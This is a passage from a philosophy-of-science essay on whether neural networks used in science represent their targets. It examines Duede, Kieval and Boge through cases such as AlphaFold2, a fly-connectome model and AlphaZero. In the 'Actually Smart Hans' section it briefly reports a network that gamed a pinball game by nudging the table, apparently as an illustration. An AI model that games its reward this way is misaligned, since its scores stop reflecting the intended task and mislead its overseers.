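Sullivan has a fallback position for readers who still think that representation requires similarity. Without making any claim about representation, she proposes that complex networks fail to provide understanding when their idealisations fail. She leaves a full account of such failure to later work, but a network's reliance on the ruler would be a plausible example, since she suggests testing networks for spurious correlations. Some philosophers hold that idealisations help scientists understand the world without representing anything in it. If they are right, we could learn from a network even if it did not represent its target.

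### A whole without meaningful parts

Duede's paper exists in two versions that answer the question differently. In March 2023, Duede concluded that networks represent their targets in the relational sense and are best understood as highly idealised models. In his March 2025 revision, he keeps the first claim but replaces the second. He now argues that we generally have no good reason to believe that networks encode "locally semantically decomposable" representations, meaning ones that we could split into stable parts, each with its own content. He calls networks' capacity to represent "largely global".

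The 2023 version is close to Sullivan's position. The 2025 version is less about how false a network's assumptions are and more about whether its parts mean anything, which was also Boge's concern when he called networks c-instrumental. This change is larger than it looks, because a model can be highly idealised and still split neatly into parts, as Schelling's does. Boge and Duede could both be right, since a network could represent its target as a whole even though nobody uses its weights to represent anything.

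Timo Freiesleben and his co-authors use the terms "elementwise" and "holistic" for a similar distinction in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*. We can illustrate it with the tide. In a simple model, the height of the water above its average level is

height = A·cos(2πt/12.42) + B·cos(2πt/12.00)

where t is the time in hours. The first term stands for the effect of the Moon, which produces a high tide about every 12.42 hours, and the second for the effect of the Sun, which produces one every 12 hours. A and B are the sizes of the two effects. This model represents the tide elementwise. To find out what the tide would be like without the Moon, we can set A to zero.

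A network trained on the harbour's records may predict the water level at least as accurately, but it need not have any weight that corresponds to A. Even so, the harbour master can learn more from it than the height at a particular hour. If she runs it for every hour of a year that the records cover, she will find that the highest tides come about every 15 days. The formula gives the same interval, because its two waves come back into step after

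1 / (1/12.00 − 1/12.42) ≈ 355 hours ≈ 14.8 days.

She has discovered a general fact about the tide from the behaviour of the whole network, without interpreting any of its weights. But she cannot use the network to find out what the tide would do without the Moon, because it has no input for the Moon and she knows of no part that stands for it.

The counting network and the difference network fit the stairwell equally well with different hidden units, which gives some support to Duede's word "stable". If training can produce either set of hidden units, it seems safer to say that the table of answers the networks share represents the stairwell than to say that the hidden units do. Duede's claim is about what we have good reason to believe, so experiments could change this conclusion.

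It is harder to say which relation connects a whole network to its target. The harbour master can decide that the network denotes the tide, just as a child can decide that a pine cone stands for a cow, but the harbour master's decision doesn't explain why the predictions come true. A correspondence between the network's function and the way the water level depends on time is a more promising candidate, but saying that the predictions are accurate because the function matches the water level is not much more than saying that they are accurate because they are accurate. When the parts of a model correspond to parts of the target, as in the formula, the correspondence can explain why the model keeps working in new circumstances. A purely global match gives substantive accounts much less basis for such an explanation, which is a reason to look at deflationary accounts.

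### The five entitlements

According to Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, something is a scientific representation of a target if and only if it has scientifically justified surrogative consequences that answer questions about the target. Scientists justify such a consequence by securing five "entitlements", which depend on one another.

Suppose an engineer asks whether a car will stop bouncing within two seconds of hitting a bump. She uses the damped oscillator equation with γ = 4 per second. If the car bounces at all, the swing shrinks to e^(−γt/2) of its initial size, which after two seconds is e^(−4), or about 2 per cent. The following table shows what each entitlement requires of her and whether Kieval thinks users of generic networks have it. He calls a network generic if it has an off-the-shelf architecture and few theoretical assumptions about the target.

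| Entitlement | What it requires | The engineer's case | Generic networks, according to Kieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Scientists infer a conclusion about the target from a result derived from the model | Only 2 per cent of the swing remains in the equation, so the real car will have almost stopped bouncing | Present in a special form, because the output already is the conclusion |
| Characterization | They interpret the elements of the model in the light of what they know about the target | X is the height of the car's body, and γ reflects its shock absorbers | Missing |
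| Relevance | The model, interpreted in this way, can answer their question with tolerable idealisations | She can ignore how the car leans in corners | Present, through choices about data processing and architecture |
| Measurement | They can justify how they measure things and how they set the model's parameters | She finds γ by timing the bounces of a test car | Present, through the choice of samples and input variables |
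| No defeaters | No fact refutes the conclusion or undercuts the support for it | The shock absorbers have not worn out since the test | No general verdict |

Kieval argues that if all five entitlements are necessary, generic networks cannot support justified surrogative inferences, because their users lack characterization. Only the "bare form" of such an inference remains, in which the model yields some result P and scientists conclude C about the target. For example, a network gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for melanoma, and the doctor concludes that the mole is probably malignant without reasoning about any part of the network.

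He thinks substantive accounts must exclude generic networks for much the same reason, since these accounts rely on assignments that users of such networks do not make.

Kieval's verdicts are not fully consistent. He explains that measurement depends on characterization, since nobody can justify a measurement without some interpretation of the variables. So if researchers have secured measurement by choosing input variables, they must have interpreted those variables. Indeed, they interpret the numbers that go into the melanoma network as colours and the number that comes out as a score for cancer. It would be more accurate to say that they have characterized the network's inputs and output but have not interpreted what lies between them.

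Whether this is enough depends on how many elements of a model need a meaning, and the definition does not give a number. The harbour master found the 15-day cycle by interpreting only dates, times and water levels. But Kieval could answer that the harbour master was reasoning about the network's predictions, not the network itself. He accepts that the predictions have content, and he distinguishes a device that produces representations from one that is a representation. A camera, for example, can produce pictures of moles without being a picture of a mole.

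The camera is an imperfect comparison, since the moles it has already photographed do not change how it works. Training has adjusted the network to fit a large collection of labelled photographs, so it now separates malignant moles from harmless ones. If anything makes the network a representation of melanoma, it is probably this general fit between its function and the disease, which a camera does not have.

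### Kieval's dilemma for deflationists

Suárez's version of the deflationary account may leave more room for networks. It describes modelling by the inferences it lets scientists draw. One could therefore count any practice of using one thing to draw conclusions about another as surrogative inference. Interpreting the parts of a model would then be only the way scientists have done it so far, and working with networks could be a new way. Kieval credits correspondence with Suárez for helping him see that this reply might work, but notes that Suárez himself discusses only cases in which people reason from parts of a model.

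Kieval argues that deflationists face an unattractive choice. If they insist that surrogative inference involves interpreting a model's parts, they must deny that a large class of successful scientific tools represent anything. If they drop this requirement, inference without such interpretation is enough, and representation may become trivial. For example, if every reliable inference from one thing to another is surrogative, a knee that aches before it rains is a scientific representation of the weather. Kieval thinks supporters of the generous view need to spell out and defend their weaker notion, but he does not think this problem refutes their view.

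The stricter view seems to have fewer drawbacks than he suggests. Doctors rely on thermometers without treating them as models of a fever, and Boge already compares networks to measuring instruments. If Sullivan's fallback is right, a network could also help scientists understand possibilities without representing its target. So it is coherent to hold that networks succeed without representing their targets, even if this departs from the common view that models teach us about the world by representing it.

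Supporters of the generous view can also distinguish a network from the knee. The knee signals only the coming weather, and its owner cannot use it to ask about any other case. A network accepts inputs that nobody has yet observed. A doctor can change the colour of a mole in a photograph and see whether the score changes, and the harbour master can get a prediction for every hour of a year. A network is therefore more like an ordinary model than the knee is, but less like one than Schelling's chessboard, where we can also change the rule that drives the result and know what the change means.

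### Whether an architecture can describe its target

Kieval offers a way out of the dilemma for some networks. The title of his 2025 chapter describes a "non-representational account" of deep learning models in science. In his 2026 paper, he accepts that a network can be a scientific representation if its designers build theoretical knowledge about the target into its architecture.

His reasoning starts from the fact that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. Someone who picks a generic network therefore commits to very little about the target, and the network may fit accidental patterns in the data or memorise the examples. Designers who know something about the target can restrict which functions the network can learn, or make some easier to learn than others. The designers of AlphaFold2, for example, built in a geometrical constraint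 on the distances between amino acids.

Kieval calls such choices "indirect characterization". They give researchers a reason, which later evidence could overturn, to expect that the trained network has picked up real structure in the target, even though they don't show what a particular weight or activation means. He thinks this reason is enough to support the bare form of surrogative inference on a deflationary account.

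The stairwell shows how a constraint can do this. Suppose the electrician knows that the two switches are interchangeable but does not know how they control the lamp. She forces the two weights into each hidden unit to be equal, so every hidden unit depends only on x1 + x2. The counting network satisfies this constraint, but the difference network does not.

She then trains the network on three of the four settings. The lamp is off when both switches are down, on when only the lower one is up, and off when both are up. An unconstrained network could fit these three observations and still predict either result for the fourth setting, in which only the upper switch is up. The constrained network must predict that the lamp is on if it has learned the three settings correctly, because the sum is 1 when either switch alone is up. The data did not include this case, so she trusts the prediction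 because of what she knew about the switches.

The constraint also represents something by ordinary standards. The electrician made the weights equal to express that the switches are interchangeable, and the constraint would misrepresent the stairwell if one switch were a dummy with no effect on the lamp. But interchangeability is a very general feature. Two switches allow sixteen different tables of answers, and eight of them treat the switches alike, including one where the lamp is always off and one where it is on only when both switches are up. Training picks one of the eight, and nobody has interpreted the individual weights it produces. The constraint may therefore represent one feature of the target without giving any meaning to what the network then learns.

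Kieval could accept this, since he mainly claims that a suitable architecture gives researchers a better reason to trust their inferences. A substantive account of representation requires a mapping between the network and its target, which a reason to trust a prediction does not provide. Such a reason might be enough on a deflationary account, which treats representation as mostly the right to draw inferences.

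But then it is hard to see why the justification must come from theory. The electrician could have taken an unconstrained network and checked its fourth answer against the lamp. A generic network that has done well on thousands of new, carefully chosen cases may deserve more trust than a theoretically elegant one that nobody has tested much. Kieval writes that networks function as scientific representations only when they encode theoretical knowledge, but then writes that such networks provide stronger warrant and generic ones weaker warrant. The second version is easier to defend, but it makes representation a matter of degree, so generic networks might also count as representations to some extent.

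The melanoma classifier shows how hard it can be to distinguish the two kinds of network. Its architecture, Inception-v3, is an off-the-shelf design for recognising objects in photographs, so it looks generic. Yet networks of this kind use the same small sets of weights at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. That assumption is reasonable for moles, since a melanoma is equally dangerous anywhere in a photograph, but the designers did not need to know about skin to make it. Kieval holds that the justification for using a network is always local and provisional. For the classifier, this would mean asking whether the architecture suits photographs of skin in particular, and its success at recognising other objects would not answer that question.

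## Case studies of how scientists use networks

Boge claims that researchers do not use weights and biases to represent anything. This is a claim about practice, so we can check it against particular cases. In most cases, researchers train a general-purpose network to predict something and have no reason to look at its weights. In a few fields, though, they design a network so that single weights, or all of them together, stand for something.

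### A weather forecast from 32 networks

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) asks what scientists understand about the world when a network makes a correct prediction. His main example is a 2021 study in which Weyn and colleagues trained networks to forecast the weather on a global grid. The networks received the values of four variables, such as the air temperature two metres above the ground, at two earlier times, along with information about terrain and sunlight. They predicted the same variables for the next two time steps. An ensemble of 32 networks did only slightly worse than a leading conventional model, although the researchers had used almost no knowledge of the weather to build the ensemble.

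Nobody asks which of the 32 sets of weights is the right one, which suggests that nobody reads the weights as claims about the atmosphere. This is weak evidence, because conventional forecasters run ensembles too. But if two conventional runs disagree, a forecaster may be able to say that one of them started with slightly warmer air over the Atlantic. Nobody can describe the difference between two of the networks in a comparable way without interpreting their weights.

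Beisbart rewrites a network's forecast as an argument with two premises:

1. At the starting time, the temperature and the other variables have certain values.
2. Their later values depend on the earlier ones in the way the network's function specifies.
3. So at the later time, the variables will have the values in the network's output.

This may be a good argument for believing the forecast. Beisbart thinks that to count as an explanation, it would also have to contain something like a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism, or fit a pattern of argument that unifies many phenomena. The second premise doesn't obviously do any of this. A conventional simulation also calculates later values from starting ones, but its programmers know that its premises include the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and explain many things besides the weather.

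The second premise might still break down into simpler ones that include a law. If it does, Beisbart says that the network "contains" an explanation, but his main point is that scientists usually can't tell whether it does. Someone who trusts that the network contains an explanation is like someone who trusts that Berta knows where the party is but doesn't know the address himself. Beisbart therefore agrees with Boge about what researchers do, but he thinks the parameters might still contain explanatory information about the weather.

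Even a complete interpretation of the network might not be enough to explain a thunderstorm. The output is a long list of numbers, and a meteorologist has to recognise the storm as a pattern in them. Many slightly different lists would show the same storm, so an account of how the network produced one particular list would include a lot of detail that is irrelevant to why there was a storm. Beisbart notes that some networks avoid this problem because they have "thunderstorm" as an output.

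The lack of interpretation can also cause practical problems. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, discuss a network that Rasp and colleagues trained in 2018 to replace a computationally demanding part of a physical climate model. It was very accurate on test cases, but it failed when the sea surface was more than four degrees warmer than usual, because its training data included no such temperatures. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh attributes the failure to the network not representing convection, the process by which warm air rises and carries heat upwards.

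Her diagnosis may be right, but the failure alone doesn't establish it. Rasp and colleagues blamed overfitting, and models with fully interpreted parameters also fail outside the range they were fitted to. A spring stretched far enough, for example, stops obeying Hooke's law, F = kx. But someone who knows that k stands for the stiffness of a piece of metal has some idea of when to stop trusting the equation. Users of an uninterpreted network can't get that from its weights, so they have to find its limits by testing it.

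### What AlphaFold2's designers built in

AlphaFold2, a network that predicts protein structures, owes much of its design to biology and geometry, whereas the weather network is more generic. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that its median error for the protein's backbone in the 2020 contest was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

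AlphaFold2 uses related sequences as well as the amino acid sequence of the protein itself. *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine* explains why these are informative. If two amino acids are close together in the folded protein, a mutation in one can create pressure for the other to mutate as well. Pairs that have changed together during evolution are therefore likely to be neighbours.

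AlphaFold2 keeps a table with a row and a column for each amino acid in the protein chain. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* describes this table as a generalisation of the contact map, a simpler table that biologists had long used to mark which amino acids touch. Each cell in AlphaFold2's table holds a list of numbers about a pair of amino acids. The designers decided which pair each cell is about, so the cell in row 12 and column 40 is about amino acids 12 and 40, but they did not assign a meaning to each number in the cell.

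Jumper and colleagues arranged the network's updates to this table in triangles of amino acids, so that the cells for two sides of a triangle help to update the cell for the third. They did this because distances must obey the triangle inequality. If amino acid A is 4 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A can be at most 9 from C. A table of distances can therefore describe a real shape only if its cells are consistent with each other.

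AlphaFold2 does not enforce the triangle inequality. Jumper and colleagues say only that the need for consistency inspired the design. The updates let information about A–B and B–C reach the cell for A–C, and training determines what the network does with it. This makes AlphaFold2 a looser example of built-in theory than Kieval's discussion suggests. The electrician guaranteed that her network would treat the two switches alike by forcing two weights to be equal, whereas the triangle updates guarantee nothing about distances.

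Although every biochemist knows that chemical bonds join the amino acids in a protein, the designers had the last part of AlphaFold2 treat each amino acid as a separate body that can move and turn freely. The network can then improve one region without adjusting all the others, but the chain often breaks while it computes the protein's shape. The intermediate states therefore do not show stages in the folding of a real protein, whose chain stays connected. Late in training, a penalty discourages broken chains, but only a conventional physical calculation after the prediction repairs them exactly, and this repair does not improve the structures' accuracy scores.

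If AlphaFold2 as a whole represents anything, it therefore more likely represents the relation between sequences and finished shapes than the process of folding. Perrakis and Sixma, whom Buijsman and Durán quote, make this point with haemoglobin. AlphaFold2 correctly predicts the fold of a single haemoglobin chain without the iron-bearing haem group, although the chain would never have that fold by itself in nature.

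None of this requires reading the weights, and users have other reasons to trust the predictions. The network gives a confidence score for each amino acid, and Jumper and colleagues found that these scores correlated fairly well (r = 0.76) with actual accuracy for 10,795 protein chains. Boge reports that there are now over 200 million predicted structures, compared with roughly 300,000 known from experiments. AlphaFold2 supports his claim about weights, but it also shows that people can assign some meaning to the inside of a network without assigning any to the weights.

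### A network wired like a fly's visual system

Boge makes an exception for models of brains, whose weights can stand for connections between neurons. But in many of the networks that neuroscientists compare with brains, the weights do not play this role. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić explains that researchers usually train an image classifier without any data from brains. They then show the same pictures to the network and to people or animals, and check whether pictures that produce similar activations in the network also produce similar activity in the brain. This method does not require matching weights with synapses, the junctions through which neurons act on one another. Grujičić argues that the results depend on how one measures similarity, and that nothing yet settles which measure matters for recognising objects.

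Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, started from the wiring instead. Electron microscopy shows which neurons in a fruit fly's visual system are connected, and by how many synapses. The team built a network of 45,669 units, each corresponding to a real neuron of one of 64 types, and connected two units only if the microscope had shown a connection between neurons of those types in the same relative positions. The weight of each connection is

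weight = sign × strength of a single synapse × number of synapses

The team took the sign of each connection (whether one neuron excites or inhibits the other) from data on the chemicals the neurons use as signals, and the number of synapses from microscopy. For the connections, training adjusts only the strength of a single synapse, which has to be the same for every pair of neurons of the same two types. For example, five synapses from an Mi1 neuron to a T4 neuron make a connection half as strong as ten would. Training also sets a response time and a resting voltage for each type of neuron, which brings the total to 734 numbers. Without the wiring data, training would have had to find well over a million.

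The team trained the network to work out how things move in film clips, without using any recordings of neurons. They repeated the training 50 times, then compared the ten best networks with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some neurons in the fly respond more strongly when the light increases, and others when it decreases. Biologists already knew which of these was true for 32 types of neuron, and the median prediction was correct for all 32. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons are the motion detectors. When the researchers kept the wiring but chose the free parameters at random, the predictions about light were still accurate, but those about the direction of motion were poor.

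Here single parameters clearly represent something, and they can also misrepresent it. The 50 training runs arrived at different parameter values, and if two of the networks give T4 neurons different response times, at least one of them misrepresents the fly. The same is true of the weights once we have fixed a unit of voltage. We could not say this of the counting network and the difference network for the stairwell, because nobody had said what their hidden units were supposed to stand for.

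Only some features of the model are claims about flies. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues stress that modellers attribute some features of a network to the brain and not others. They give the number of units in a layer as an example of a feature that modellers don't attribute. Lappalainen and colleagues do attribute it to the fly, at least approximately, but they don't suggest that flies learn to see as the network did, by correcting errors on film clips.

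The fly model shows that a number set by gradient-based training can still have a meaning. This does not refute Boge's weaker claim, which concerns networks that people use as models of patterns in data, because the fly model is a model of a nervous system.

### Masses learned from orbits

In 2023, Lemos and colleagues described a network that is harder for Boge to set aside, because its target is the solar system. They trained it on observations of the orbits of the planets and other bodies. According to Beisbart, they built the network as a graph in which each connection stands for the force between two bodies. They also built in two of Newton's laws: a body's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass, and two bodies pull on each other equally hard in opposite directions. During training, the network had to learn the masses and how the force depends on the bodies and their positions.

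The network learns a number for each body that stands for its mass. This number has a clear meaning because the network divides the force by it. Nobody reads the individual weights that compute the force, but their combined output has a physical meaning. Lemos and colleagues then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that gives the same results as the network, and found Newton's law of gravitation.

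As with the mass on the spring, the motion determines only ratios. If we double all the masses and all the forces, every orbit stays the same, so we can learn from the orbits that one planet is ten times as heavy as another, but not how heavy either is.

Boge's claim allows for exceptions with the words "in general", and the learned masses are one of them. They have a meaning only because the designers set aside a place for them. Beisbart calls the network a case of "explanation in, explanation out", which is a little harsh, because the designers supplied the framework but not the masses or the way that gravity weakens with distance. Astronomers who work out a planet's mass from the motion of its moons also rely on Newton's framework, and we still say that they have discovered the mass.

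Beisbart adds that the network's variables count as forces only because humans interpret them that way. The analysis showed that certain variables took the values of the gravitational forces, in suitable units, but not that the network recognised them as forces. This matters to whether the network has representations of its own. The learned numbers can still be called scientific representations, since those depend on their users anyway.

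### Networks that store a picture or a quantum state

Sometimes a network's whole set of weights represents one particular thing. A neural field is a network that takes a position as its input and returns what is at that position. To store a photograph, for example, an engineer trains a network to turn the coordinates of each point into the colour at that point. She gets the picture back by running the network on the coordinates of every point. Other neural fields store three-dimensional scenes, which people can view from new angles.

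An image classifier uses the same weights for every photograph, but each picture needs its own neural field. The field's inputs are only coordinates, which are the same for every picture of the same size, so everything that distinguishes the dog picture from the tractor picture has to come from the weights.

We can write down a very small neural field for a strip that is black on the left and white on the right. If 0 is black, 1 is white and x is the position along the strip in centimetres, then

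brightness = max(x − 3, 0) − max(x − 4, 0)

This gives 0 up to x = 3, rises to 0.5 at x = 3.5, and stays at 1 from x = 4 onwards. The two biases, −3 and −4, set where the edge begins and ends. If we change them to −5 and −6, the edge moves two centimetres to the right. Single parameters are easy to interpret in such a small field, but in a field for a whole photograph, a single weight can affect the colour of many points at once. People who use the field treat the whole set of weights as a representation of the photograph, and they don't need to know what each weight does.

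Physicists use networks in a similar way to describe quantum systems. Suppose a system consists of many spins, each of which can be up or down when measured. Its quantum state assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every combination of ups and downs, and the squared size of the amplitude gives the probability of finding that combination. Forty spins have 2^40 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, so listing every amplitude is impractical. In 2017 Giuseppe Carleo and Matthias Troyer proposed instead using a neural network that takes a combination as input and returns its amplitude. To find the state with the lowest energy, a physicist adjusts the network's weights until the energy, calculated from the equations of quantum mechanics, is as low as she can make it.

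The counting network can serve as a neural quantum state for two spins if we divide its output by √2. If 1 stands for "up" and 0 for "down", the amplitudes are as follows.

| first spin | second spin | amplitude | probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | 0 | 0 |
| down | up | 0.71 | ½ |
| up | down | 0.71 | ½ |
| up | up | 0 | 0 |

In this state, the spins always point in opposite directions. The difference network gives the same amplitudes, even though its hidden units respond to different things. Input values between the two spin directions could distinguish the networks, but a measured spin never takes such a value, so neither network gets anything right about the quantum state that the other gets wrong. If both represent the state, they must do so through the amplitudes they compute and not through their hidden units.

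Scientists and engineers, then, do use the weights of neural fields and neural quantum states to represent something, if the weights are taken as a whole. Boge can accept this, since he allowed in 2024 that a network's function as a whole might represent certain aspects of a system, though he called this a rather limited sense of representation. It is less limited here than for the weather network, because these weights are meant to record one particular picture or state. Neither case fits his sense of "model" very well, since a neural field mostly records one image or scene instead of extending patterns to new cases, and a physicist can train a neural quantum state without measurement data.

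### Getting knowledge out of a trained network

Even if nobody gave the weights a meaning beforehand, researchers can still study a trained network to try to learn about its target. Kieval objects that the methods for doing this explain the network rather than the world, and the cases give his objection some support.

Jumper and colleagues followed how AlphaFold2's predicted structure changed from layer to layer. For one protein, the prediction was correct early on. For another, called Orf8, it changed several times, and the network needed almost all its layers to get it right. These results help show which proteins are hard for AlphaFold2, but they provide little evidence about how Orf8 folds in a cell, because the network was not imitating that process.

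Boge discusses a similar case from particle physics, a study by Chang and colleagues. They simulated collisions, some of which produced a hypothetical new particle, and trained a network to pick these out. The network received only basic measurements, such as the momentum of the particles that reach the detector. Physicists would normally combine such measurements to calculate the mass of the particle that had decayed. To test whether the network also relied on this mass, Chang and colleagues reweighted the collisions so that every mass was equally common, which removes the bump that a new particle produces in the distribution of masses.

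In one version of the simulation, this reduced the network to guessing. In another, where the new particle interacted differently with matter and antimatter, the network still did somewhat better than chance until the physicists also removed the information about the angles at which electrons and their antiparticles flew off. The network had evidently relied on the mass and, in the second version, on the angles as well. The physicists had written the simulations and already knew that these quantities mattered, so they learned about their network rather than about the physics, as Kieval would expect.

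Other researchers have learned about the world without looking inside their model. Beisbart discusses work by Knüsel and Baumberger, who trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, on the history of the Earth's temperature and the factors that influence it. The model reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included human influences, which suggests that human activity is at least part of the cause. The same method would work with a neural network.

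The conclusion is about the climate, but it depends on more than the model. Beisbart points out that the model has to track the real connection between the inputs and the temperature, and that the input being changed must not be a proxy for some other cause that the model leaves out. Suppose a network predicts drownings from ice cream sales. If we set the sales to zero, it may predict fewer drownings, but only because hot days increase both. To avoid such mistakes, researchers must already know a fair amount about the causes. They can then learn something about the target from the network's behaviour, even if they haven't interpreted any of its parts.

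In chess, the knowledge did come from inside a network. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. They searched its activations for patterns that distinguished its chosen lines of play from worse ones, and treated these patterns as possible concepts. They kept only those that helped teach a weaker network and seemed less typical of human games. Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles.

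Four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this type of puzzle. The correct answers were also AlphaZero's own moves, so the grandmasters had become better at predicting AlphaZero. But AlphaZero's record in actual games shows that it is very strong, regardless of how anyone interprets its activations, so agreeing with it is good evidence of playing well. The grandmasters therefore seem to have learned something about chess and not just about a program.

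Chess is an unusually favourable case, because its rules are completely known and the results of games show who plays better. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar pattern in a protein network has no comparable check and would have to test it in the laboratory. Kieval is therefore right that an interpretation of a network is not yet knowledge of the target. But such interpretations can still help researchers learn about the target, since researchers can use them to decide what to test.

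### The "Actually Smart Hans" problem

Researchers often find a concept in a network by looking for one they already have. In 2020 Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict a pendulum's position from its earlier positions. All the information had to pass through three units in the middle of the network. The researchers had not given the network the strength of the damping or the spring constant in the pendulum's equation, but when they plotted the units' activations, one unit tracked the damping, another tracked the spring constant, and the third did almost nothing.

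Boge points out that this was easy only because the researchers knew which quantities to plot. Even then, the plots would have been harder to read if one unit had stored the sum of the two quantities and another their difference. The network would have had the same information, since a sum of 7 and a difference of 3 can only come from 5 and 2, but a plot of either unit against the damping alone would have looked like a cloud of points. A physicist who had the two concepts might have thought of trying combinations, but one who lacked them would have had little idea what to try.

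This leads Boge to what he calls the "Actually Smart Hans" problem. Clever Hans was an early twentieth-century horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Machine learning researchers speak of a Clever Hans problem when a network succeeds through features that happen to work in training and testing but fail elsewhere. One network got very high scores in a pinball video game by repeatedly nudging the table so that the ball kept triggering the same switch, though nudging a real machine that much would have tilted it and ended the game.

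Boge worries about the opposite possibility, that a network may rely on features that really are present throughout the data and predict well, but for which no human has a concept. Scientists would then make successful predictions without knowing why they succeed, and would lack the concepts they need to build their own theory. He calls the relevant parts of the network "functional concept proxies" because he thinks they serve some of the functions of concepts without being concepts. In his view, the network's lack of real concepts makes the problem worse, because a system that had the new concepts might be able to teach them to us.

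None of Boge's main examples is a clear case of the problem. The physicists already had the concepts of mass and damping, and could hardly have recognised them in the networks otherwise. Boge argues partly by extrapolating from history. Physicists took a long time to develop concepts such as spin and entanglement, and he thinks a network might come to rely on something equally strange. He also cites research by Ilyas and colleagues, which suggests that some features generalise well across ordinary images but are invisible to people, and that the tiny changes that fool image classifiers destroy these features.

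The AlphaZero study comes closer to an actual case, since the program apparently used ideas that were unusual even among grandmasters. But the problem may not always be permanent, because people could learn at least some of these ideas from examples. Boge accepts that interpretability methods may help, but expects them to be less useful when a network relies on many new and complex concepts at once, as might happen with a replacement for quantum physics.

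It is also hard to know when we have the problem. If a unit matches no quantity that scientists have thought of, it may be tracking something new or picking up an accident of the data. Success on the original data can't settle which, because a network that relied on such accidents would succeed there too. Beisbart suggests that if a network made correct predictions in an extremely broad range of cases, it would be plausible that it was tracking real laws or causes. He thinks the range of present networks is too narrow for this argument, and that they may be relying on correlations.

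## What a network needs in order to hold representations of its own

A network needs representations of its own to have concepts, as opposed to Boge's proxies. Philosophers have developed several tests for whether a state inside an animal or a machine represents something, but they disagree about which tests matter.

To compare the tests, suppose engineers have trained an image classifier on labelled photographs. One of its hidden units is active for most photographs of dogs and few others, so the engineers call it the dog unit.

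### Carrying information

The engineers run the classifier on 1,000 new photographs, half of which show a dog. The dog unit is active for 450 of the 500 dogs and for 50 of the other pictures. Before we check the unit, a photograph is as likely to show a dog as not, which information theory counts as one bit of uncertainty. If the unit is active, the probability of a dog rises to 90 per cent, and if it is inactive, the probability falls to 10 per cent. Either way, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The mutual information between the unit and dogs is the difference:

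H(dog) − H(dog | unit) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty, and the second term is the uncertainty that remains once we know the unit's state.

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske tried to build representation out of information of roughly this kind. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) calls his project the most sustained attempt to close the gap between the two. One reason for the gap is that mutual information is symmetric, as Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models*. Dogs carry 0.53 bits about the unit, but no dog represents the unit. Representations can also be false, whereas information can't, as *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out. If a wolf activates the dog unit, the activity indicates only that the picture probably contains a dog or something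 similar. That is true, even though we may want to say that the unit has made a mistake.

Dretske's solution was that a state gets its content while an animal is learning, from whatever the state carries information about during that period, and can occur in error afterward. Networks seem to suit this idea because their training has a definite end. Suppose the training photographs included no wolves, so the unit was active only for dogs. Jerry Fodor's objection is that a wolf would also have activated the unit during training if the engineers had included one. The unit was therefore carrying information about dogs-or-wolves all along, so responding to a wolf after training is not an error.

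Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brains. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) describes a region of the human brain that responds more to faces than to other objects. Researchers named it the fusiform face area in 1997. Two years later, others found that it also responded when bird-watchers looked at birds and car experts looked at cars, so it may serve expert recognition in general. Statistical models can separate features that usually occur together, but only those a researcher has thought to include.

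### Having a function

A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to do so. Ruth Millikan and others use this idea to explain how a representation can be wrong. When a frog snaps at a small black pellet, the state that triggered its tongue is in error, because natural selection kept the mechanism behind it for helping frogs catch food. Millikan focuses on whatever uses the state, and on what must be true of the world for that use to succeed in the normal way.

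Nicholas Shea holds that representations are internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and that interact in processes serving a task or function. On his view, both learning and natural selection can establish functions.

The dog unit does fairly well by this standard. Training shaped the weights around the unit because they reduced the network's errors, which they did because the unit's activity correlated with the presence of dogs. If a wolf activates the unit, later layers process the picture as they would a picture of a dog, which is an error relative to the task. But supporters of function-based theories disagree about such cases. As Harding (2023) notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, some would usually deny that a state misrepresents anything when it works as it always has and only the environment is unfavourable.

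*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for a 2026 conference talk, raises two doubts about applying such theories to networks. First, training may not be the right kind of selection or learning process. Second, networks learn mostly from texts and photographs that people made, so their states might represent only these human representations and not the world.

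The doubt about training seems the weaker of the two. If trial-and-error learning can give functions to a rat's brain states, it is hard to see why error correction could not do the same for a network's states, unless it matters that an engineer chose what counts as an error.

The doubt about human-made data is more serious. The dog unit reduced errors whenever somebody had labelled a picture "dog". If the labellers had also used that label for statues of dogs, training would have favoured a unit that responded to statues too. One could reply that people mostly applied the label because the pictures showed dogs, and that this indirect connection through people is enough. The abstract treats this kind of reply as plausible but far from trivial to defend. It also considers an entirely new theory for networks, but says that such a theory might turn out to be the old one with adjustments, or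 might no longer justify studying networks with the methods of cognitive science.

### Sharing structure

Theories of internal representation often rely on shared structure, which van Fraassen also uses to explain scientific representation. A single unit has no structure to match anything, so we have to look at how the network's states for different things relate to each other. Suppose the average activations for wolves, cats and tractors lie at distances of 2, 4 and 9 from the average for dogs. The order of these distances matches how closely each thing resembles a dog, with wolves the most similar and tractors the least.

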